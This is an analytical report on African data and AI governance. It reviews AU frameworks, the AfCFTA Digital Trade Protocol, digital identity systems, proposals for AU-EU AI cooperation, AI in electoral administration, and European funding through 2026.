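The AU's non-binding framework has had some success. Senegal based its data strategy on it, and Nigeria considered it when drafting its own. By the time of the 2024 paper, eleven countries, including Egypt, Ghana, Rwanda and Mozambique, had asked the AU for help applying the framework. GIZ, which had supported the writing of the framework, also leads the technical support. Some interviewees doubted that AU members had been genuinely involved.

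Critics also think the framework asks governments to do too much. The wider problem, in which a state takes on tasks before it has the staff, money and institutions to carry them out, has been called "premature load bearing". In 2024 only twelve African countries had a national data strategy, an AI strategy or both.

A later study, Munga's *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative* (2026), is somewhat more hopeful. Using a Carnegie Endowment collection of 1,034 African digital laws, policies and regulations, she finds that the continent's policies are more integrated than they appear when read country by country, and that data has become a dominant concern since 2021. But governments that share priorities can still have incompatible rules. For example, two countries that both care about data protection may each refuse to recognise the other's safeguards.

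### The Digital Trade Protocol

The AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol comes closest to a binding rule in favour of data flows. Musoni, Karkare and Teevan had to rely on a leaked draft from February 2024. They thought governments might overuse its exceptions and noted that many annexes were unfinished. They also reported concerns that it borrowed too much from the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and favoured foreign software companies by protecting their source code.

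The final text, the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*, requires member countries to allow data transfers for digital trade, including transfers of personal data. It also bars them from making another member's companies use local servers. Once the protocol is in force, a Ghanaian payments company could serve customers in Rwanda from servers in Accra, provided both countries have ratified it.

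Rwanda could still restrict the transfer to protect its security or to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective". It would have to show that the restriction was not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism and went no further than necessary. An annex is supposed to define the legitimate objectives. African Union heads of state adopted that annex and seven others in February 2025, according to the AU's *Decision on the Adoption of Draft Legal Instruments* (2025). Another of the eight sets criteria for when a government may demand source code, so the AU has at least addressed two of the concerns in the 2024 paper.

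The protocol also requires every member to have a legal framework for protecting the personal data of people engaged in digital trade. This could help with the problem the Nigerian court identified, although members only have to "endeavour" to set up a regulator.

The protocol's biggest gap for AI developers is probably government data. With one exception, it does not cover information that a state holds or that others process for it. It would therefore exclude most weather records, census results and public hospital data, which are among the datasets researchers might most want to combine.

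The protocol also needs 22 ratifications to take effect, as Biometric Update's *AU Protocol on Digital Trade expected to boost DPI in Africa* reports. In July 2026, a forum in Lagos was still calling on governments to ratify it faster, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026).

### Digital identity and other shared systems

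The same forum called for more digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that other services depend on. For example, a trader with a Togolese digital ID could use it to open a bank account in Benin if the two countries recognised each other's digital IDs.

Musoni and colleagues write that conditions attached to European loans led Nigeria to speed up its data protection law. They cite *Digital ID systems in Africa* (2023), which Musoni wrote with Ennatu Domingo and Ogah.

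The law did not resolve the issue, however. After a data breach at Nigeria's identity agency, critics accused the data protection regulator of being lenient with a fellow government body. An identity system holds information on millions of people, who are left unprotected if the regulator can't act against the state.

India offers African governments another model. In 2023, Musoni and colleagues described how India built a set of public digital systems called India Stack. They reported that some African countries were considering India's data protection bill as an alternative to laws based on the GDPR. The bill gave the state wider access to data for security purposes than the GDPR does, which may appeal to governments more than to their citizens.

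Connecting identity systems across borders is harder than building them. The World Bank funded a programme to create a regional identity system in West Africa, but governments considered data on people's movements too sensitive to share while the region was politically unstable. The AU introduced a framework for linking digital identities in 2023, and one of the annexes adopted in 2025 covers the same subject, but neither can remove the security fears that held back the West African programme.

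### A continental regulator and rules for each type of data

Musoni and colleagues want the AU to use the revised Malabo Convention to create a Continental Data Protection Body, modelled on the board that brings together the EU's national data regulators. The body would oversee the convention, consult national regulators and advise governments on how to interpret AU texts on data transfers.

The new body, however, would have the same weaknesses as the convention. It would have no clear authority over the many countries that have not ratified the convention, including most of the largest economies. The EU's board can rely on one data protection law that applies in every member state, but Africa has no similar law. National regulators would also need more money. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the chair of the Senegalese parliament's law committee called for African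 data protection authorities to have greater means to act. The Kenyan policy brief suggests letting that country's regulator keep part of the fines and registration fees it collects.

The other main proposal, which is more practical, is for the AU and its members to sort data by type and set different rules for each. Health, financial and children's data would need strict protection, while climate and farming data could move more freely. In agriculture, for example, governments would list which non-personal data may leave the country and on what conditions. This would directly address the problem in Senegal, where harmless data can't be transferred until the privacy regulator gives permission.

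The AU has begun to do something similar for health. In October 2026 its members validated a continental health data framework meant to guide national laws and let countries share data securely for purposes such as tracking disease. allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the text still has to go through the AU's policy process. Health data is hard to start with because it is so sensitive, but governments have an obvious reason to share it when an epidemic crosses a border.

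## How could Africa and Europe cooperate on AI, and what say would Africa have?

Musoni and her co-author Verengai Mabika want the AU and the EU to write a common framework of AI rules. They wrote their undated commentary after AU and EU leaders met in Luanda on 24 and 25 November 2025, and ECDPM was promoting it on its website by 25 January 2026.

The framework would combine the EU's regulatory experience with the AU's Continental AI Strategy and Data Policy Framework. It would also follow UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. African governments would set their own agenda and borrow from European law where it suited them. Musoni and Mabika hope the rest of the world will use the framework as a reference.

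They ask for a roadmap with milestones, but they don't say whether the framework would be a treaty or guidelines. African states would probably ratify a treaty as slowly as they did the Malabo Convention. Guidelines would be quicker, but governments could ignore them as they do the AU's existing ones.

### What the two sides agreed in 2025

Musoni and Mabika call the Luanda declaration weak and largely aspirational, and on AI they are right. The Council of the EU's *Joint Declaration 7th African Union (AU)* (2025) mentions AI in only one sentence of its 49 paragraphs. In that sentence, the leaders resolve to develop "regional innovation ecosystems", including trustworthy AI that respects intellectual property. They welcome the AU's Digital Transformation Strategy but don't mention the AU's AI strategy, its data framework, or the risks that worry Musoni and Mabika, such as biased algorithms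 and exploitative uses of data.

Alex Vines of the European Council on Foreign Relations called the summit as a whole "mostly perfunctory" in an AFP report carried by Club of Mozambique. Portugal's foreign minister called it a success in the same report, but he was praising the agreements on migration and mobility.

Musoni and Mabika prefer the communiqué that foreign ministers issued in May 2025. They write that it committed both sides to aligning their AI governance frameworks on the basis of shared values, but the African Union's *Joint communique* (2025) contains no such commitment. Ministers supported AI that respects human rights, and called for AI strategies, digital governance frameworks and research partnerships. Elsewhere they promised to work towards "stronger alignment in multilateral fora", but this was about diplomacy in general.

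The communiqué was still the more ambitious of the two texts. In it, ministers agreed to support a single African data market as part of the AfCFTA, which would address the problem Musoni had studied with Karkare and Teevan. The leaders left that promise out of their text six months later.

The leaders promised an implementation plan within six months, by late May 2026. In June, the European Commission reviewed a year of its digital diplomacy in a note published as the Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026). The note reported only that the summit had welcomed both sides' digital strategies and supported further cooperation.

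### What the joint framework would contain

One of the three principles Musoni and Mabika propose is to prevent "digital colonialism" by supporting AI models, infrastructure and datasets made in Africa. A health chatbot trained mainly on American records, for example, may misunderstand how a patient in rural Zambia describes her symptoms. Local data could reduce such errors, and local companies would keep more of the income. This support is probably the most expensive of their ideas, and they don't estimate its cost.

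They also want Europe to help strengthen data protection authorities and AI offices. This applies Musoni's 2023 argument about regulators with "teeth" to foreign policy.

The last principle is to assess risks before using AI, including a fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems such as biometric identification. An interior ministry that wanted to use facial recognition to find suspects in a crowd would first have to work out whom the cameras will scan, how often the system misidentifies people, and who checks a match before the police make an arrest. The paper recommends the EU AI Act as a model for limiting AI in both regions to what is legally necessary.

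They add regulatory sandboxes to these principles so that African developers could test their products and show that they meet EU requirements. Sandboxes are appealing because compliance is expensive. Lawyers Hub, a digital policy organisation in Nairobi, puts the initial cost of complying with the AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000, and at more than €400,000 with annual maintenance, according to iAfrica (2026). A Kenyan credit-scoring company could use a sandbox to find gaps in its records before spending that much.

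Its usefulness would depend on who ran it. If Kenya's regulator ran it, a German or Portuguese regulator would have no obvious reason to accept the results unless the EU had agreed to recognise them. Musoni and Mabika don't discuss recognition, although it would be a good subject for the negotiations they want.

### Disputes over data and sovereignty

Musoni and Mabika think Africa and Europe must first deal with old disputes over data. They write that European companies in Africa put compliance with the GDPR above local law, and so bypass African regulators. They name no companies, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

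The problem is plausible, however, because the laws differ even where African governments copied the GDPR. Kenya requires many organisations that handle personal data to register with its regulator, and the Worldcoin companies broke the law partly by collecting scans before they had validly registered. The GDPR has no general registration requirement, so a European company could follow it and still break Kenyan law.

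The other dispute is that the EU promotes data flows with strong safeguards, while many African governments want to keep data under local control for economic and security reasons. But the EU is also trying to reduce its own dependence on foreign technology companies, and African negotiators can fairly point this out when Europeans object to African concerns about sovereignty.

### What the EU's delay changes

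The EU's "digital omnibus" became law in July 2026, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Musoni and Mabika wrote that the omnibus postponed large parts of the Act in November 2025, but it was only a Commission proposal then.

The authors thought the delay raised doubts about the Act's usefulness to partners hoping to learn from it. The delay most weakens their proposal on impact assessments, which are among the postponed duties, because African governments will have little European experience of these assessments to learn from until at least 2028.

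In other ways the delay helps their case, because it gives African companies more time to prepare and the two sides more time to set up sandboxes. In *The AI Scramble*, a commentary on the Lawyers Hub report, Gichana (2026) takes the EU's reforms as a sign that some duties were heavier than expected, particularly for start-ups. She warns that such costs could shut African firms out altogether, which is a good reason to borrow selectively, as Musoni and Mabika recommend.

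The delay also shows the danger of copying EU rules. Kenya's draft AI law follows the EU's risk categories, but Kenya had no vote when the EU changed its timetable. A joint framework could at least require each side to consult the other before making such changes.

### One framework or many agreements

Gutheil and Erforth, in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that the AU and the EU should accept the variety of views within both unions rather than seek the "unified vision" that Musoni and Mabika ask for. They want governments to be open about their interests and to cooperate pragmatically.

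The EU's recent dealings with Kenya look more like that. The two launched a digital dialogue in Nairobi on 18 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* that they agreed in November to link their AI sectors and explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers. Morocco has a similar dialogue with the EU that also covers computing for AI.

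According to Whitehead's headline, the EU and Kenya have also closed their talks on data adequacy. An adequacy decision is the Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there from the EU without extra safeguards. The Commission must formally adopt such a decision after talks end.

Bilateral deals like these can produce results much faster than continental negotiations. But they favour countries that already have working laws, and they could make it harder to share data within Africa. When the Commission judges a country's data protection, it also considers the rules for sending data on to other countries. Kenya might therefore have to be stricter about sending Europeans' data to a neighbour with weaker laws.

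### What Musoni wants European money to do

In her January 2024 brief, Musoni wrote that African governments' own AI funding was too small and that most investment would come from abroad or from companies. She wanted governments to use Global Gateway to direct money towards the infrastructure they needed. She has also warned that foreign investors can steer African AI policy towards their own strategic interests. So she wants European funding without European control over African rules, but she doesn't explain how governments should accept one while preventing the other.

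Musoni and colleagues made more detailed requests in the last chapter of their 2024 paper on data flows. They began with an existing programme on data governance in sub-Saharan Africa, planned to run from January 2023 to July 2026. The EU contributed €30 million to the programme's budget, Germany €20 million and France just under €0.5 million. The programme helps the AU and its members write data policies, prepares data centre projects for European lenders and supports practical uses of data.

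The authors recommended that Team Europe, the EU's name for joint action by its institutions, member states and their agencies, should:

- improve coordination between the AU, the AfCFTA Secretariat, the regional blocs and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development;
- support local priorities, since the EU's model may not suit countries with different capacities and interests;
- combine investment in data centres with measures to make them secure and affordable;
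- help governments make their own data usable and shareable;
- pay to digitise national statistics offices, and to set up and run data protection authorities and AI offices.

Mozambique's national data centre is only half-used, which is a good reason to think about users as well as buildings. Paying for regulators is riskier, because a regulator that relies on European grants might hesitate to investigate a European company. Musoni has long argued that regulators need financial independence.

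### AI in African elections

Musoni made her most specific proposal for cooperation in *Artificial intelligence for electoral administration and management*, a November 2024 brief for the European Think Tanks Group. She looked at the public bodies that run elections, while most of the debate was about deepfakes and disinformation. She drew partly on a workshop in Accra with African and European participants.

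She found evidence that electoral bodies in South Africa, Eswatini, Madagascar and Nigeria used AI for tasks such as managing voter registers, answering voters' questions, authenticating voters and detecting cyber threats. The full extent of this use was unclear. Workshop participants said that many officials didn't realise their tools contained AI, and that some electoral bodies were reluctant to admit using it because they had no internal policy.

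African electoral bodies hold sensitive data and don't always keep it safe. In 2024 someone stole a biometric device used to register voters in Ghana, and a breach at South Africa's electoral commission exposed candidates' data. Musoni also feared that politicians could press a weak electoral body to hand over voter data for targeted advertising.

Musoni proposed that Africa and Europe write guidelines on which AI tools electoral bodies should buy, who to buy them from, and how to use them. Team Europe would extend its data protection training to election officials. Global Gateway would pay for data centres and powerful computers, with some of the money going to training and voter education.

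The guidelines are the best part of the plan because they are cheap and fill an obvious gap. The EU AI Act would help only a little in writing them. Its election category covers systems intended to influence results or voting behaviour, so it probably leaves out software that removes duplicate names from a voter register. That software could still stop thousands of people from voting if it treated people with similar names as duplicates.

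Her request for infrastructure is in tension with her warnings elsewhere in the brief about foreign interference and dependence on imported technology. European-funded computers in an electoral commission could become a campaign issue even if they worked perfectly. Many commissions also still use manual systems, so they may need reliable electricity and internet access long before they need powerful processors.

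### What Europe has funded

On 21 May 2026 the Commission held a "Tech Business Offer" event on AI in Brussels with government representatives from Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania. The purpose was to find business opportunities and joint investments. Digital Watch's *EU and Africa deepen cooperation on AI investment and digital infrastructure* also describes talks about investment and infrastructure. A month later, African AI developers signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies in Bologna (Whitehead, 2026, *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna Under G7-Endorsed AI Hub*).

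Europe also pays for some of the public work Musoni wants. *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South*, an article by the French development agency (AFD), describes a project in Senegal financed by the EU, France and Germany. The project supports the national AI strategy by training public officials, helping start-ups and opening up data.

| What Musoni and her co-authors asked for | What Europe has done |
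|---|---|
| Training in data protection | Trained people in Nigeria and Kenya by 2024 (Musoni) |
| Better digital networks | Supported a 90,000 km fibre network in Nigeria and a submarine cable with landings in East Africa (Council of the EU) |
| AI infrastructure in Africa | Agreed to explore a shared computing facility with Kenya (Whitehead) |
| AI guidelines for electoral bodies | Lawyers Hub was still proposing an AU-EU agreement in May 2026 (iAfrica) |
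| A joint AI framework | Opened separate digital dialogues with Kenya and Morocco (Council of the EU) |

Europe has been more willing to fund cables and business deals than to share rule-making with Africa. Africa Confidential's *Europe is betting €200 billion on Africa and economic security* (2026) reports that Global Gateway, which began as an ethical alternative to Chinese lending, now favours European business. The €200 billion is earmarked for Africa from 2028, and only part of it is likely to go to digital projects.

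A commercial approach can still serve African interests if it brings affordable computing and customers for African products. Musoni and Mabika want more opportunities for European investors, but they also ask for incentives to bring African AI to the EU market. The Commission measures its success partly by the "international outreach of EU tech companies", which is trade from Europe to Africa.

AI governance has at least come up at other AU-EU meetings. Security officials from the two unions put its role in peace and security on their agenda in Addis Ababa in November 2026 (allAfrica, 2026).

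### Seats in global forums

In January 2024, Musoni wrote that international forums had excluded African voices and that developers had therefore not seriously considered African needs. She saw signs of progress in the number of African experts on the UN's AI advisory body and in the AU's admission to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2023. South Africa would hold the G20 presidency in 2025, after India and Brazil, so developing countries would have three years in a row to set its agenda. But she warned against "tokenism", meaning inviting Africans to attend without letting their views affect the outcome.

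By that test the results are modest. The UN advisory body could not make binding decisions. Musoni and Mabika credit South Africa and the AU with getting ubuntu into the G20 leaders' declaration in November 2025. That was a diplomatic achievement, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, boycotted the meeting.

Mentioning ubuntu also has little effect until someone turns it into a rule. Musoni and Mabika want it to steer innovation towards shared problems rather than maximum profit. They also want communities to take part in decisions about data and receive a fair share of the benefits. Such a role for communities would add to European data protection, which gives most rights to individuals.

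Musoni, Karkare and Teevan describe a Kenyan project that shows how this might work, although they don't present it as an example of ubuntu. Rural communities appointed data stewards and collected information about water sources and relations between farmers and herders. They used it to find broken equipment and attract money for borehole repairs. A joint framework could support similar projects, which would give ubuntu a practical meaning and answer critics who say it is used superficially.

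### More regulators, little influence

The Lawyers Hub report is the best test of Musoni's hopes for African influence. It was launched in Nairobi on 12 May 2026, at the Africa Forward Summit, according to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy*. AFD, the French development agency, supported the work, so this study of Africa-Europe cooperation had European backing.

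According to the paper, Africa has 39 working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015, but this growth has brought little influence over global AI rules. African countries are largely absent from the AI bodies of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Europeans and North Americans dominate the committees that write international technical standards. The EU wrote its AI Act without African input.

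This suggests that building regulators won't automatically bring international influence, but it doesn't undermine Musoni's case for building them, since their main job is to protect people at home. Standards committees need engineers who can attend meetings for years, and a data protection authority with a small budget can't easily spare them. Gichana reports that African regulators' lack of money and technical staff also weakens them in negotiations with technology companies.

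Lawyers Hub's proposals resemble Musoni and Mabika's but are more precise:

- a regular dialogue on AI between African and European data protection authorities;
- a $200 million fund for African AI governance over five years;
- an AU-EU agreement on AI in elections, before the 2027 votes;
- African participation in the EU's adequacy process;
- a joint research consortium led by African scientists.

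The fund would be worth $40 million a year, or about $730,000 for each AU member. That could make a big difference to a small regulator, though it wouldn't buy much computing power. The dialogue would be the easiest to start because regulators could hold it without a treaty. Changing the adequacy process would be much harder because EU law sets the procedure and requires a committee of member states to approve the Commission's decisions.

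### Whether computing power matters more than rules

Some researchers and officials put more weight on hardware. AFD reports that participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi named limited computing capacity, poor connectivity and skills shortages among the main obstacles to AI in Africa. In its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, the Global Center on AI Governance asks for a global fund to build computing capacity in developing countries. Lawyers Hub estimates that Africa receives only 2.5% of global AI investment.

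If African developers rent their computing from foreign companies, those companies can raise prices or withdraw service regardless of any AU-EU framework. Musoni and Mabika partly accept this argument, since they include infrastructure in their first principle. But computing capacity wouldn't give Africans much control if foreign companies owned it.

Minerals and energy could give African governments bargaining power. The Africa-Europe Foundation's *Strategic dialogue on AI geo economics and Africa Europe value chain partnerships* concludes that Africa brings "minerals, energy, and youth" while Europe brings "capital, technology, and governance". That division of labour leaves Europe in charge of governance, much like the one Musoni and Mabika want to end. African governments would do better to trade access to minerals for computing facilities and a role in writing the rules.

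African countries can also bargain with countries outside Europe. The Stimson Center recommends that they include cooperation with other developing countries in their AI strategies, and that the AU take part in UN talks on lethal weapons.

The EU's experience suggests that a region can influence AI companies through its rules even if it doesn't lead in the technology. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading AI models, but they follow European rules when they want European customers. Africa has more people than the EU but much less money to spend, and its market is split among 55 countries. A company that dislikes Botswana's AI rules can leave Botswana and lose little business, but it would be more reluctant to leave the whole continent. The single African data market that ministers endorsed in May 2025 might therefore strengthen Africa's bargaining power more than another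 declaration with Europe would.
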